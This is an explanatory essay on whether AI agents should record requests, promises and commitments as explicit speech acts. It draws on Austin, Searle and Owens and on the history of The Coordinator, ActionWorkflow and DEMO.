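# Should AI agents track requests, promises and commitments as explicit speech acts?

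## What requests, promises and commitments are

A speech act is something a person does by saying something. Someone who says "could you send me the report?" makes a request, someone who answers "I'll send it by Thursday" usually makes a promise, and someone who says "that's all I needed" may close the request. Philosophers of language developed the theory of these acts in the 1950s and 1960s. Software designers applied it to office messages in the 1980s, and later to the languages programs use to send each other messages. Since 2025, researchers have returned to it for language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses and takes actions through software tools.

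When an agent writes "I'll send it by Thursday", the system around it can leave the sentence in a transcript, where it may never be reread, or record it as a promise, noting who made it, to whom, for what, and whether it is still open. A record lets people check on Thursday whether the agent kept the promise. But somebody has to decide what, if anything, the agent committed to, and the speaker and hearer do not always agree.

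On Monday Ana asks Ben, who may be a person or an agent, for a financial report by Thursday. Ben answers, "I'll send it by Thursday." On Wednesday a colleague writes in the same channel, "We don't need that report any more." Has Ben promised anything, and if so, does he still owe the report on Wednesday evening?

### Saying as doing

The idea that speaking is a way of acting comes from *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. A person who says "I do" before the registrar is getting married, not reporting a marriage. Austin called such an utterance a "performative". He added that the circumstances must be appropriate, and that very often the speaker or other people must also do something else.

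Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, separated the content of an utterance from the act that the speaker performs with it. "Will Ben send the report?", "Ben will send the report" and "Ben, send the report!" share the content that Ben sends the report, but the first is a question, the second a prediction and the third a request or an order. Philosophers call the kind of act the force of the utterance, and Searle later wrote an utterance as F(p), a force F applied to a proposition p. Knowing p is not enough to determine F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", whose force nobody can infer from the words alone. Likewise, "Ben will send the report" could be a forecast, a plan or a promise.

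Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* sorts speech acts into five classes, mainly by the point of the act, the psychological state the speaker expresses, and what Searle calls direction of fit. Direction of fit is whether the words should match the world or the world should come to match the words.

| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | State expressed | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
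| Assertive (at first "representative") | commits the speaker to something's being true | words to world | belief | Ben: "The report is in your folder." |
| Directive | tries to get the hearer to do something | world to words | want | Ana: "Could you send me the report?" |
| Commissive | commits the speaker to a future action | world to words | intention | Ben: "I'll send it by Thursday." |
| Expressive | expresses an attitude to a presumed fact | none | varies | Ana: "Thanks for being so quick." |
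| Declaration | makes something so by saying it | both | none | Ana: "I'm closing this request." |

Searle illustrated direction of fit with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. At the end the two lists are identical. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective corrects his list. But if the shopper was supposed to buy bacon and bought pork chops, he can't fix his mistake by changing his list. A record of promises involves both kinds of list. Ben's promise is like the shopper's list, because if Thursday passes without a report, rewording the promise won't fix that. The entry describing his promise is like the detective's list, and if it has "Friday" where Ben wrote "Thursday", somebody should change the entry.

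Directives, such as requests, and commissives, such as promises, matter most for coordinating work. Searle writes a directive as ! ↑ W (H does A) and a commissive as C ↑ I (S does A). The upward arrow means that the world is to change to fit the words, W and I stand for a want and an intention, and H, S and A stand for hearer, speaker and act. Because both classes have the same arrow, Searle wanted to merge them. He considered treating a promise as a request to oneself, or a request as placing its hearer under an obligation, but could make neither work. Software that recorded an obligation for Ben as soon as Ana sent him a request would therefore be wrong, because he takes on the obligation only when he accepts.

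A general who asks a private to clean the room has probably given an order, and the private may have to comply even before replying. But that duty comes from an earlier arrangement between them. The computer scientist Terry Winograd helped develop the theory behind The Coordinator, an office email program that made users label requests and promises. In *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (1987), he points out that managers don't ask each worker to come in every morning, because "You're hired" already covers that request.

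Ana can close the request by declaring herself satisfied, whereas Ben's "done" is an assertion, which may be false. Searle compares declarations like Ana's to an umpire's call, which stands for the purposes of the game even if the umpire misjudged the play. He adds that almost every declaration needs an institution behind it, meaning a set of rules beyond those of the language. In an office, custom or software can supply those rules.

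### When an utterance is a promise

Searle's 1965 paper gives nine conditions for a sincere promise. Some apply to any serious talk, which requires that the parties share a language and that the speaker is not joking, acting in a play or under threat. The rest apply only to promises or take a special form in them.

A promise has to concern the speaker's own future act. Ben cannot promise that the auditors will sign the accounts, though he can promise to see that they do. The hearer must also want the act, and the speaker must believe that she does. A teacher who tells a lazy student "I promise you I will give you a failing grade" if the paper is late has issued a warning, even though he used the word "promise". Finally, it must not be obvious that the speaker would do the act anyway. Searle remarks that a happily married man who promises his wife not to desert her in the next week is likely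 to cause more anxiety than comfort.

Next, a sincere promise requires the speaker to intend to do the act. If Ben says "by Thursday" only to end the conversation, he has still promised, but insincerely. To cover such cases, Searle revised the condition so that the speaker need only take responsibility for having the intention.

Searle considered requiring that the speaker be able to do the promised act, but left this condition out, reasoning that anyone who intends to do something already thinks it possible. That belief can be wrong. If Ben has lost access to the accounts and does not know it, he can sincerely make a promise that he cannot keep. The gap between belief and ability is wider for agents. An agent can write "I'll check again tomorrow" when nothing in its tools or runtime will start it again tomorrow, which could fairly be called an "empty commitment". *Accomplishment*, a Communications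 of the ACM column on the same tradition, treats ability as something the hearer judges. Ana's trust in a promise rests on her judgement of Ben's competence, sincerity and capacity (time, resources and favourable circumstances).

Searle's essential condition for a promise is that the speaker intends the utterance to put him under an obligation. In Dickens's The Pickwick Papers, Mr Pickwick's landlady thinks he has proposed to her, but he has not promised to marry her because he never meant to bind himself.

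This makes promising depend on what goes on in the speaker's mind, which is awkward if the speaker is a program. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah held instead that a promise is valid whenever the promiser behaves in a way that others can reasonably take as showing an intention to be bound. The philosopher David Owens rejects this test. His *A simple theory of promising* (2006) describes a groom who believes he is at a rehearsal, with an old flame standing in for his bride, when the ceremony is real. His conduct looks like a vow, yet surely he is still free to marry the woman he loves. Owens also reports that Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, concedes that courts may still enforce inadvertent promises, to make proof easier and to prevent abuse. These practical reasons apply fairly well to agents, since Ana can read what an agent wrote to her but is in a poor position to establish what it intended,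 or whether it intended anything.

### Intention, prediction, promise, obligation

"I'll send it by Thursday" can involve four different things. Ben may have an *intention* to send the report, which he could have kept to himself. He may be making a *prediction* that it will go out. He may be making a *promise*. If he is, he then has an *obligation* to Ana, which is a state of affairs between them rather than an utterance, and lasts until something ends it.

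Owens distinguishes predictions, statements of intention and promises by what each requires of the speaker. Suppose Ana asks Ben for a report and he says, "The figures usually arrive on Tuesday, so I expect you'll have it by Thursday." He must not mislead her, he needs decent grounds for the forecast, and he should warn her if it starts to look wrong. A timely warning discharges these duties. He would have much the same duties if he sincerely told her what he currently plans to do. A promise also requires him to deliver the report. If he has promised it by Thursday and warns Ana on Wednesday night that it will be late, he behaves better than if he had said nothing, but he still owes her the report.

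A promise is distinguished by the obligation it creates, not by how confident it makes the listener. In another of Owens's examples, you want to be sure that I will stay away from a party, and I tell you that my doctor expects me to be in bed for the next 48 hours. That may reassure you more than any declaration of my fickle intentions. Yet if the doctor is wrong, I am free to go to the party, perhaps after warning you, whereas a promise would have obliged me to stay away. So a system that scored messages by how likely the action was to follow would not be measuring whether anyone had promised. Speakers can also opt out of promising. Someone can coherently say "I've decided to do it, and you can plan on it, but I'm not promising", which removes the obligation but leaves the plan in place.

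Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "commitment" in two senses. In their work on intention around 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used it to mean an agent's persistence in its own goal. The agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it, that it never can, or that the reason for having it no longer applies. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Munindar Singh wrote about social commitments, which are obligations that one party, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor.

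Commitment as persistence and commitment as obligation give different answers in the case of Ana and Ben. On Wednesday Ben reads the colleague's message, believes it, and drops the goal because the reason for it is gone. The persistence sense allows this, but he may still owe Ana a report. Conversely, Ana may release Ben from his obligation, and Ben, who has half the tables done, may carry on anyway. From here on, "commitment" without qualification means the obligation.

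### Who can let Ben off

According to Owens, people want promises partly because they want authority over what somebody else does, for its own sake and not just to help them predict events. Ben's promise gives Ana the right to require the report, for good reasons or bad. It would be a strange sort of authority if she had to exercise it, so she can also release Ben by waiving the right. Owens distinguishes release from refusing the promise at the outset, which Ana could have done by saying "don't promise, just see how the week goes". The philosopher Stephen Darwall reaches a similar view from the more general claim that people have the standing to make demands of one another. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes, he likens a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on a recipient who declines it.

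T. M. Scanlon traces the duty to keep a promise to the expectations that the promiser has deliberately raised, rather than to authority. Owens objects that a prediction can raise the same expectations without creating the same duty. Their disagreement matters less here because both accounts allow Ana to release Ben from his promise. Scanlon's principle requires the promiser to perform unless the other party consents to his not doing so.

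It is sometimes unclear whether a promise is valid. For example, a smoker might make the town's only tobacconist promise to sell him no more cigarettes, even if the smoker later begs to release him from the promise. Owens doubts that this promise is valid, and thinks most people would be unsure whether a tobacconist who gave in had wronged the smoker.

The colleague's message raises a more everyday difficulty. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this philosophy to assistants in group chats, and uses "standing" to mean the authority to release a particular commitment. Under its rule, Ana has standing over Ben's promise, as does anyone she has named to decide about it and anyone the operator's policy allows to release it. Rank does not confer standing, so Ana's manager has none by default, while a junior colleague she left in charge does.

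Under this rule, the colleague's remark "We don't need that report any more" could be any of three things. It could be an attempt to cancel the request, which has no force unless the colleague has standing. It could be second-hand news that Ana has changed her mind, which is evidence that she has, but Ben should ask her. Or it could rest on a fact, such as the board meeting having moved to next month. Anybody may supply such a fact, but Ben should check it before he drops the work. A short message to Ana settles the matter in the first two cases and would do no harm in the third.

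### Choices for a designer

Anyone who builds a system to track such exchanges must first decide who labels each act. Ben could pick "promise" from a menu, a program could infer it from his words, or a message format could require a label on everything. Inference is difficult because wording doesn't reliably show which act someone is performing. Winograd notes that a person can commit himself with "I guess" or a facial gesture, and Searle notes that "I didn't, I promise you I didn't" is an emphatic denial rather than a promise. Winograd chose to let people interpret the language and have the program handle only what they had explicitly declared, which avoids guessing by the program but gives users extra work.

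The minimum record is perhaps a debtor, a creditor, an action, a deadline and a status. The conditions of satisfaction, meaning what must happen for the request to count as fulfilled, are harder to write down. Winograd denied that these conditions are objective realities; they depend on how each party understood the request. Ana may want audited figures while Ben has a draft in mind, and a clear entry can hide that difference.

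It also matters who can read the record and who can change it. If Ben's manager can read every open promise, Ben may become more careful about making any. Permission to change the record matters more. If a colleague can mark Ana's request "cancelled" and Ben's software acts on that status, the colleague can in practice release Ben from his promise, whether or not any theory of promising would allow it.

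The last issue is what happens after a breach. Winograd's diagram of how a request proceeds shows that a promiser can back out, but he says it does not cover the consequences. On Friday morning, a system might do nothing, remind Ben, notify Ana, or start a process that ends in compensation. If Ben is an agent, compensation requires a person or company behind him who can pay.

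## The Coordinator: office email that made users label requests and promises

In the 1980s Action Technologies, a company in Emeryville, California, sold The Coordinator for IBM-compatible personal computers. Users had to start each new message by choosing its purpose, such as making a request or an offer, because the program had no general command for writing one. The program then tracked the exchange until someone closed it.

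### Where it came from

Fernando Flores developed the underlying model in his 1981 dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, *Management and Communication in the Office of the Future*. He also trained people in what he called "communicative competence", and Winograd describes the software as growing out of that training. Winograd reports that people communicated better, with or without a computer, once they could distinguish the kinds of commitment that arise from a request and the dates that go with them.

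In 1986 the two men published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which argued that much research in artificial intelligence rested on mistaken ideas about intelligence. According to a summary in the Communications of the ACM column *Accomplishment*, the book held that experts do not work by following rules, so it is doubtful that a machine that only follows rules could match them. Given this view, the two were unlikely to build a program that inferred what office workers meant.

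In 1988 Flores, Graves and colleagues argued in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* that systems supplying managers with ever more data had largely failed, because managers want information only when they have to act on it. Email had then added a pile of messages. Even other researchers who designed computer systems kept apologising for being two weeks behind with their email. The Coordinator was supposed to help users answer a simpler question, "What do I have to do now?"

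### The conversation for action

Flores and Winograd called their model the "conversation for action". It describes what can happen after one person asks another for something. Most of the things the two parties then say move the exchange from one state to another, and in each state only a few kinds of speech act make sense. Somebody who has not yet promised can decline, for example, but somebody who has promised can only cancel. For Ana's request to Ben, the states are these:

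| State of the request | What Ana can do | What Ben can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | cancel the request | promise, decline, make a counter-offer, or report that he has already done it |
| Counter-offer made | accept it, cancel the request, or make a counter-offer of her own | wait for her answer |
| Promised | cancel the request, or ask how it is going | report completion, or cancel his promise, with or without making a new one |
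| Reported complete | declare herself satisfied, or decline the report, which takes the request back to "promised" | wait for her answer |
| Closed, with Ana satisfied | nothing further | nothing further |
| Closed, without satisfaction | nothing further | nothing further |

In any open state, either party may also back out or propose different terms. A similar network covers exchanges that begin with an offer.

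An eventful week could take Ana and Ben through most of the table. On Monday she asks for the financial report by Thursday, because the board meets on Friday morning. Ben does not expect the last figures until Thursday evening, so he makes a counter-offer of Friday afternoon. That is too late for Ana, so she makes her own counter-offer of the main tables by Thursday and the text whenever he can manage it. Ben promises. On Wednesday the accounts system goes down, so he cancels that promise and makes a new one, for the tables by eight on Friday morning. At half past seven on Friday he reports completion. Ana opens the file, finds that the comparison with last year is missing, and declines his report, so the request goes back to "promised". Twenty minutes later he sends a corrected file and reports completion again. Ana declares herself satisfied, which closes the request.

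Every move in this model is something that Ana or Ben says, so sending the file is not a move. If Ben reports that he has finished, the request's state changes whether or not he has done the work, and it is up to Ana to check.

The request ends successfully only when Ana declares that she is satisfied, but people often skip that step. Winograd points out that if Ana can see that the report has arrived, Ben may never announce it, and if she then says nothing for a while, both may assume she is satisfied. Software that requires an explicit declaration will keep showing the request as open after both of them consider it finished.

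The model also distinguishes closing a request from satisfying it. If Ben had cancelled on Wednesday without promising anything new, the conversation would have been closed, because neither he nor Ana would have been waiting for the other's next move. Yet on Owens's account of promising, he would still have owed Ana the tables, an obligation the model doesn't track.

Finally, the model has only two parties. If a colleague writes on Wednesday that nobody needs the report any more, the state of the request does not change until Ana cancels it or Ben backs out. This fits the rule that a bystander cannot release Ben from his promise. The model works less well if Ana has left the colleague in charge while she is away, because it can represent a delegate only as someone acting under Ana's name.

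### Writing and answering a request

To make her request in The Coordinator, Ana would pick "Request" from the main menu. The program prompted her for an addressee, anyone who should get a copy, a "domain" (a keyword grouping related conversations) and a short heading. She could then type whatever she liked under the question "What is your request?" The word "Noon?" was enough if she and Ben often had lunch together.

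When she had finished, the program prompted her for three optional dates: a respond-by date, a complete-by date and an alert date. Flores and colleagues explain the first two with a case much like Ana's, in which somebody needs a financial report for a meeting on Thursday. The complete-by date is the time of the meeting. The respond-by date has to fall early enough for the requester to get the figures some other way if the answer is no. Experienced users almost always filled in at least one date, and the designers were surprised by how much the dates contributed to effective exchanges. That seems plausible, since a respond-by date lets the requester ask for any refusal to come early, which ordinary email leaves to chance.

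Ben would answer by choosing from a menu that the program generated from the current state of the conversation.

| When Ben answers | Choices that move the request along | Choices that leave its state as it was |
|---|---|---|
| for the first time | Promise, Counter-offer, Decline, Report-completion | Acknowledge, Free-form, Commit-to-commit, Interim-report |
| after promising | Report-completion, Cancel, Cancel/New-promise | Free-form, Interim-report |

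"Acknowledge" sent a standard note that the request had arrived. "Free-form" was for questions, comments and anything else that did not fit the structure. "Commit-to-commit" covered replies such as "I'll let you know by Thursday if I can do it", in which Ben promises only to answer. This distinction is useful because in ordinary email such a reply is easy to misremember as a promise of the report itself. In The Coordinator, the request stayed unanswered until Ben said yes or no.

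Each choice produced a message with some standard text. "Promise" gave "I promise to do as you request", and "Counter-offer" began "No; I counteroffer". Ben could add to these words or replace them. The designers found that a surprising number of replies contained only the standard text.

The labels helped people find things later. The Coordinator filed messages by conversation, and its main menu could list "My promises/offers", "My requests", conversations awaiting the user's response or somebody else's, and "Commitments due" on a given date. Users could narrow a search by date, domain and person, so Ben could find everything he had promised to finish next week on a particular subject. The lists also separated conversations awaiting a user's response from the user's promises, which an inbox mixes together. If Ana offers to check Ben's figures, for example, it is Ben's turn to respond, but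 he has not promised her anything.

Unless the user asked for more, the lists showed only open conversations. That is sensible for somebody deciding what to do next, but it also means that a promise Ben had cancelled outright would disappear from the ordinary view along with the ones he had kept. Ana could still find it in the records, but the default lists would not show that it was the third promise he had dropped since March. The designers wrote that the program had "no magic for coercing people to come through with their promises". It helped people see their open conversations and change commitments they could no longer meet.

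### People label, and the program does not read

The Coordinator stored, sent and displayed the text of a message without trying to understand it. Flores and Winograd had already denied in their book that they wanted a computer to understand speech acts by analysing sentences. They wanted to make users aware of the structure of their exchanges and give them tools for working with it. Suchman (1993) quotes this denial in *Do Categories Have Politics?* before arguing that the labels serve to discipline workers.

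The obvious advantage is that the program did not have to infer what kind of act a message was meant to perform. When a user picked "Request" from a menu, the message was clearly a request, even if its only text was "Noon?", though the label did not specify what would satisfy the request.

But the record was accurate only if users labelled their messages correctly. Suppose Ben picks "Promise" and replaces the standard text with "I'll see what I can do". The program lists a promise, though Ana has read something weaker. Or suppose he picks "Free-form" and writes "Sure, Thursday is fine". Ana has her promise, but the program still lists her request as unanswered, because free-form messages did not change the state of a conversation. And if they settle the matter over lunch, the program has no record of it until one of them types it in.

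Labelling also takes effort, although Flores and colleagues say users did not experience it as an extra job, because choosing from a menu replaced some of the typing. This is easy to believe for replies, since Ben could promise with a couple of keystrokes. It is less convincing for the message that opens a conversation, where Ana still had to write her text and also deal with a domain, a heading and three dates. Deciding what one was doing also took effort, but the designers counted this as a benefit. Asking "Am I making a request here?" was part of what they called coaching, and they hoped people would carry the habit into conversations away from the computer.

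Flores and colleagues report that people sometimes disparaged programs like The Coordinator as "missionary software", meaning that outsiders with a dogma were imposing change on an unwilling population. They don't say who coined the phrase. They replied that workers would probably reject, ignore or subvert a tool forced on them, and that The Coordinator was better understood as educational software. The two descriptions are fairly close, because a program that teaches users a theory of conversation while they are trying to send an email is educational, but the users may not have chosen to be taught.

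### What the designers conceded

Most of what one might say against The Coordinator appears somewhere in its designers' own papers, often with the best examples.

Flores and colleagues accepted that making an act explicit changes it. Someone who wants a visitor to leave can look at his watch and start stacking the papers on his desk, but saying "I request that you leave" is socially quite different. "My, but it's chilly in here" may get a window closed more politely than an order would, and "I request that you close the window" sounds stiff. A message labelled as a request could sound just as unfriendly, especially to new users. Flores and colleagues expected groups to get used to this, and perhaps they did.

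A problem that was harder to fix was that users could no longer hint. In ordinary email, Ana can write "It would be interesting to see the third-quarter figures some time" and wait to see whether Ben treats it as a request. If he doesn't, he hasn't refused her. In The Coordinator, she would have had to decide whether to label the message "Request".

Users could always send a free-form message or open a "conversation for possibilities", a separate category for discussion that might later lead to requests. The designers call this an easy answer and admit that it is incomplete. Once a request button exists, a reader can take any message sent without it as not a request, so the labels affected even the people who avoided them. If Ana sends her musing about the third-quarter figures as free-form, Ben can reasonably ignore it and say so afterwards.

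The designers said The Coordinator suited offices where people broadly agreed on who could ask whom for what, and that it was most successful where users felt confident of their position. Users did not need to be equals, but they did need to know, among other things, which requests they could turn down without suffering for it. Everyone's menu included "Decline", but a junior employee who did not dare to use it would promise too much and then have a dated record of having failed. Flores and colleagues concede that in an unstable organisation it can be very useful to float a suggestion and see how people respond, which the labels prevented.

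They also assumed a fair amount of goodwill. People did not have to be selfless, but they had to see honest dealing as in their common interest. Winograd adds that every organisation has conflicting goals, and that a system that assumes ideal cooperation may fail because of behaviour its analyst puts down to stupidity or sabotage. He cites a study of a factory introducing a computerised production-planning system. Its schedulers spent nearly half their time in meetings, competing over shop capacity, and one of them compared the process to "butting heads". An expediter said that getting a part out depended on trust built over time with people in other departments. A list of requests and promises would have recorded the outcome but little of how they reached it.

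Winograd's longest example comes from a Norwegian hospital ward for children with respiratory problems, which Jens Kaasbøll had studied. No computer system was involved, and Winograd uses the ward to consider what one might do there. After the morning's medicines, the nurse who had given them went through the papers with each of the other nurses in turn. On one fairly quiet day this took nearly four hours, of which at most thirty minutes were effective paperwork. Only a small part of those thirty minutes went on updating and comparing the records. For the rest, the nurses talked about matters that came up as they went through the records: a forgotten test, a medicine that had never arrived, a dose that ought to change. If a program had kept the records consistent by itself, as an efficiency expert would want, the nurses could have lost the occasion for these conversations.

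Kaasbøll also observed that nurses who made mistakes could face lawsuits from patients and punishment from the hospital, so they had a reason not to record them. People would likewise be careful about what they put in any record of promises that a manager or a court can read, and the more its contents mattered to them, the more careful they would be. Winograd concludes that some conversations will always happen outside the system, and that the records reflect what people chose to declare for their own purposes.

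### How people used it

The designers thought the product worked. Winograd wrote, without giving measurements, that it had improved "work capacity and effectiveness in a variety of settings". According to the Communications of the ACM column, half a million computers ran it. The columnist also recounts a 1987 demonstration at which a host from Action Technologies showed that he could manage twice as many projects with The Coordinator as the columnist could with Unix email. The columnist adopted the practice and reports that he soon saw the same gains.

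Neither figure is strong evidence for the labels. The demonstration compared a vendor's representative who knew his product with a visitor who used something else, so some of the difference may come from the two people. The half million is a count of machines, so it would include any whose owner sent everything as free-form and never opened a list of promises.

Such owners may have been common. *Groupware in practice* (Bullen and Bennett, 1990) looked at how work groups took up commercial "groupware", the kind of team software to which The Coordinator belonged. People often said that email was the most valuable thing these products gave them, although they did not use even the email features fully. The features that were new in groupware tended to go unused. Many groups found them hard to fit into their routine, and group calendars saw little use.

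This is only weak evidence against speech-act labels, because the same thing happened to shared calendars, and nobody thinks calendars rest on a mistaken theory of language. Features that need a whole group to take part fail easily. If Ana labels her requests and Ben answers everything in free-form, her lists fill up with requests that look unanswered, and she will probably stop consulting them. Flores and colleagues wrote that success depended on a new shared culture in which people took the labels seriously, and that most managers did not think of poor coordination as a problem they had, even though they met its consequences every day. Such managers would have little reason to learn a new vocabulary for coordinating.

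Some of the faults therefore lay in wording and training, and a later version or a better course could have fixed them. "I promise to do as you request" is an odd thing to write to the person at the next desk. Programmers adapting the product for Italy were told to avoid the Italian word for "request" because "Only the government requests", whereas other people "invite". Changing that word did not change the model. Date prompts and menus can also be made quicker or friendlier.

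Better wording would not let people hint at a request again, though, or stop them from reading meaning into a missing label. Those problems arise because everybody has to declare which messages are requests. Nor would better wording help a junior employee who is afraid to press "Decline", because that fear comes from the office, and the model is simply built on the assumption that people are free to decline. A designer could reduce these problems by labelling less of what people write, which is roughly what Winograd learned from experience.

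In a later article, *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) defends explicit labels by comparing them to bookkeeping. He also reports that The Coordinator and the products that followed it worked much better for managing engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than for structuring exchanges among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He gives no numbers, but he had helped design the approach and had little reason to invent the disappointing result. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people welcome explicit structure where they already use paper forms and rigid special-purpose software, and tend to resent it where they have been getting by with email.

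The rule explains the designers' earlier concessions. A change order is already an explicit request, so labelling it as one doesn't take away anyone's chance to hint, and the firm has usually settled who may issue it and who has to act on it. Researchers trading half-formed ideas have more to lose from labelling their messages. This was a problem for The Coordinator because a general-purpose email program has to serve both uses.

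## ActionWorkflow: the same loop applied to routine business processes

Action Technologies' next system, ActionWorkflow, handled particular business processes, such as reviewing a job candidate. *The Action Workflow Approach to Workflow Management Technology* (Medina-Mora, Winograd and colleagues, 1992) describes how an analyst first mapped the process, showing who would ask whom for what. Users of The Coordinator had labelled each message as they wrote it, but in ActionWorkflow the map supplied the labels. An interviewer could therefore report completion by submitting an evaluation form, without choosing anything from a menu.

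### The loop between customer and performer

Most workflow software of the time specified how a form or a scanned image travelled from one desk to the next. Medina-Mora and colleagues thought this left out why the form mattered. A customer who gives a supplier an order form hands over paper and information, but also requests goods and commits to pay for them. They wanted software to track the request and the commitment, and to attach the forms to them.

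The basic unit of ActionWorkflow is a loop between a "customer", who wants something done, and a "performer", who agrees to do it. The two may be colleagues, as in the paper's main example, where a personnel director asks a personnel manager to run a review.

| Phase | What happens | In the candidate review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The customer requests something, or the performer offers it, on stated conditions of satisfaction | The director asks the manager to manage the review |
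| Agreement | The two settle the conditions, including the dates | The manager agrees once the interviews have dates |
| Performance | The performer does the work and declares it complete | The interviewers submit their evaluations, and the system declares the review complete |
| Satisfaction | The customer declares the result satisfactory | The director declares satisfaction, or doesn't |

The ActionWorkflow loop is the conversation for action drawn without most of its exits. The parties can still ask for clarification, renegotiate or change their commitments at any phase. The paper also acknowledges that people spell out only part of what they agree on and leave the rest to shared assumptions and standard practice.

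### One review, many loops

A performer often needs somebody else's help, and then becomes the customer in another loop. To send Ana her report, Ben may have to ask a colleague, Carla, for the sales figures. Carla then owes Ben the figures and Ben owes Ana the report, but Carla owes Ana nothing. Each loop is separate on the map, and connecting lines show which phase of one loop depends on another.

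In the candidate review, the manager fills in an online form with the position, the skills required and the names of the interviewers. The system then opens a loop for scheduling the interviews. This loop sensibly belongs to the agreement phase of the main one, because the manager can't promise the director a completion date until the interviews are scheduled. The Coordinator left this to Ben's judgment, so he could promise Ana her report without having asked Carla anything.

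Once the manager and the director have an agreement, the system opens a parallel loop for each interviewer, with the manager as customer. Each interviewer sees a list of evaluations due, opens the form, fills it in bit by bit and submits it. If the form has not arrived a day after the agreed date, the system sends a reminder. When the last form is in, the system declares the main loop complete and emails the director, who still has to judge the result.

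The software now performs some of the speech acts itself. The system declares the review complete on the manager's behalf without asking the manager, even if one of the forms contains only a single word. The paper describes no step at which an interviewer accepts or declines. The interviewers may have agreed while somebody was arranging the dates, but if they did not, the system was chasing them for something they had never promised.

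### How the system kept track

A central server kept two databases. The definitions database held the types of loop, the acts available in each, the forms that went with them and the links between loops. The transactions database held the history of finished loops and the current state of open ones. When somebody acted, the server worked out the loop's new state and what each participant could do next, given their role. Translating programs connected the server to a company's existing software, such as order-entry systems, mail systems or Lotus Notes (a product for sharing databases and forms across an office).

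The definitions allowed for three kinds of link:

- A subordinate loop has to finish before its parent can, as scheduling does in the candidate review.
- A triggered loop runs independently. Selling an item may start a reorder, but the sale does not wait for it.
- A resolving loop supplies a decision, such as a credit approval that determines whether the firm accepts an order.

The server could also apply rules when somebody performed a certain act, when a loop changed status or when a deadline passed. The designers initially assumed that a person would take every step, and automated only those for which they could state a rule. Under one such rule, the server responded to a cancellation by asking a manager to deal with the resulting problems. This improved on the conversation for action, which showed that a promiser could back out but not what should happen afterwards. However, the improvement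 covered only consequences that the analyst had foreseen.

Another rule closed all the subsidiary loops once the main loop ended, whether in success, failure or cancellation. If Ana cancels her request, the system can tell Carla to stop work on the figures. Carla made her promise to Ben, so he has the authority to release her, and the rule in effect does this for him. This usually spares Carla pointless work. But if Ben also wanted the figures for next month's budget, the rule has released her without consulting him.

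### Loops and tickets

Many offices now manage work with a task tracker, in which each piece of work is a "ticket" with an assignee, a due date and a status. An ActionWorkflow loop includes most of this information and adds the relation between the person who requests the work and the person who does it.

| | Ordinary ticket | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | The assignee | The performer |
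| Who asked for it? | Sometimes only the person who typed it in | The customer, who has to be satisfied |
| Did that person agree? | Usually unrecorded, since somebody else can assign the ticket | Recorded, with conditions and dates |
| Is it finished? | One status, "done" | The performer's report, then the customer's verdict |

Suppose that on Monday Ben's manager assigns him a ticket for the financial report, but Ben is on leave until Friday. The ticket reads "Ben, due Thursday", and Ana could easily take that for a promise. A loop would instead show a request that nobody has accepted. The status "done" is also ambiguous. If Ben sets it, he may mean that he has sent a file, that Ana likes it, or only that he wants the ticket off his list.

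The difference is one of degree. Many trackers record who opened a ticket, and a team that adds steps for accepting the work and approving the result has more or less built a loop. Most teams reasonably leave these steps out for small jobs. If Ben has to correct a spelling mistake on a web page, asking him to promise and Ana to declare herself satisfied may take longer than the correction. The steps are more useful when the performer might refuse, or when the performer and requester could disagree about whether the work is finished.

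### Evidence from offices

The designers' experience with change orders and researchers led Winograd to a rule of thumb that explicit structure is welcome where work already has a structure. Hiring in large organisations fits this rule because law and company policy had long required regular procedures and accountability. Winograd reports several successful applications on Lotus Notes, including some that handled hiring documents and meetings. An interviewer who already has to file an evaluation loses little when software records who asked for it.

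This is a designer's report, and Winograd does not compare an office that used loops with a similar one that used something simpler. The hiring system in the 1992 paper also provided online forms, automatic reminders and a status page, any of which might please a personnel department that had been working from paper. Finding out what the loops contributed would require running the same process on software with the same forms and reminders but no recorded agreement or acceptance.

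Such evidence is hard to find. In *Completing the Loops*, Denning and Medina-Mora (1995) mapped course scheduling at George Mason University to show how the method works, but Medina-Mora had helped design it. Kethers and Schoop (2000), who were from outside the company, used three case studies in *Reassessment of the Action Workflow Approach* to judge whether the loops suited business process modelling, and discussed both advantages and shortcomings. They were testing the maps, so their results don't show whether people who worked with the software kept more of their promises.

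Teaching notes from the University of North Carolina nearly reverse Winograd's rule. They say the model suits unstructured work but is too heavy for repeated processes, where people don't have to negotiate an agreement each time. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Winograd was describing what people will tolerate and the notes describe what people need. Clerks who process hundreds of identical orders may not resent an agreement phase, but a simple routing slip would probably serve them just as well. The loop is perhaps best suited to work that is regular enough to map but in which people can still say no.

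Pangaro (1994), in *Critique of Action Technologies' "Business Process Methodology"*, argued that customers can't fully state their conditions of satisfaction in advance, because they can judge a result only by using it, long after the negotiation and somewhat after delivery. He was assessing the workflow market for a client, and relied on product literature and demonstrations rather than on using the product. The company's marketing staff answered that another loop could be added. That would handle the new request but leave the first one recorded as satisfied. If Ana accepts the report on Friday and finds on Monday that the totals are wrong, her first request stays marked "satisfied" because she declared it so, even though Ben didn't deliver what she needed.

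Pangaro also criticized the paper's claim that the loop is the same in every culture, language and medium. He pointed out that people interpret a promise in light of their relationship, and that a promise to one's boss differs from a promise to a colleague. The sequence of moves might be the same in both cases, but a record that shows "agreed" for each would omit the difference that matters most to the person who agreed.

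### DEMO

The most developed relative of ActionWorkflow is DEMO (Design and Engineering Methodology for Organizations), a method for analysing organisations that Jan Dietz first presented in 1992. *The Deep Structure of Business Processes* (Dietz, 2006) builds on both the conversation for action and the workflow loop. Dietz describes what he calls transactions, which nest as workflow loops do. In each transaction, one party requests something, the other promises it, does the work and states that it is done, and the first party accepts the result.

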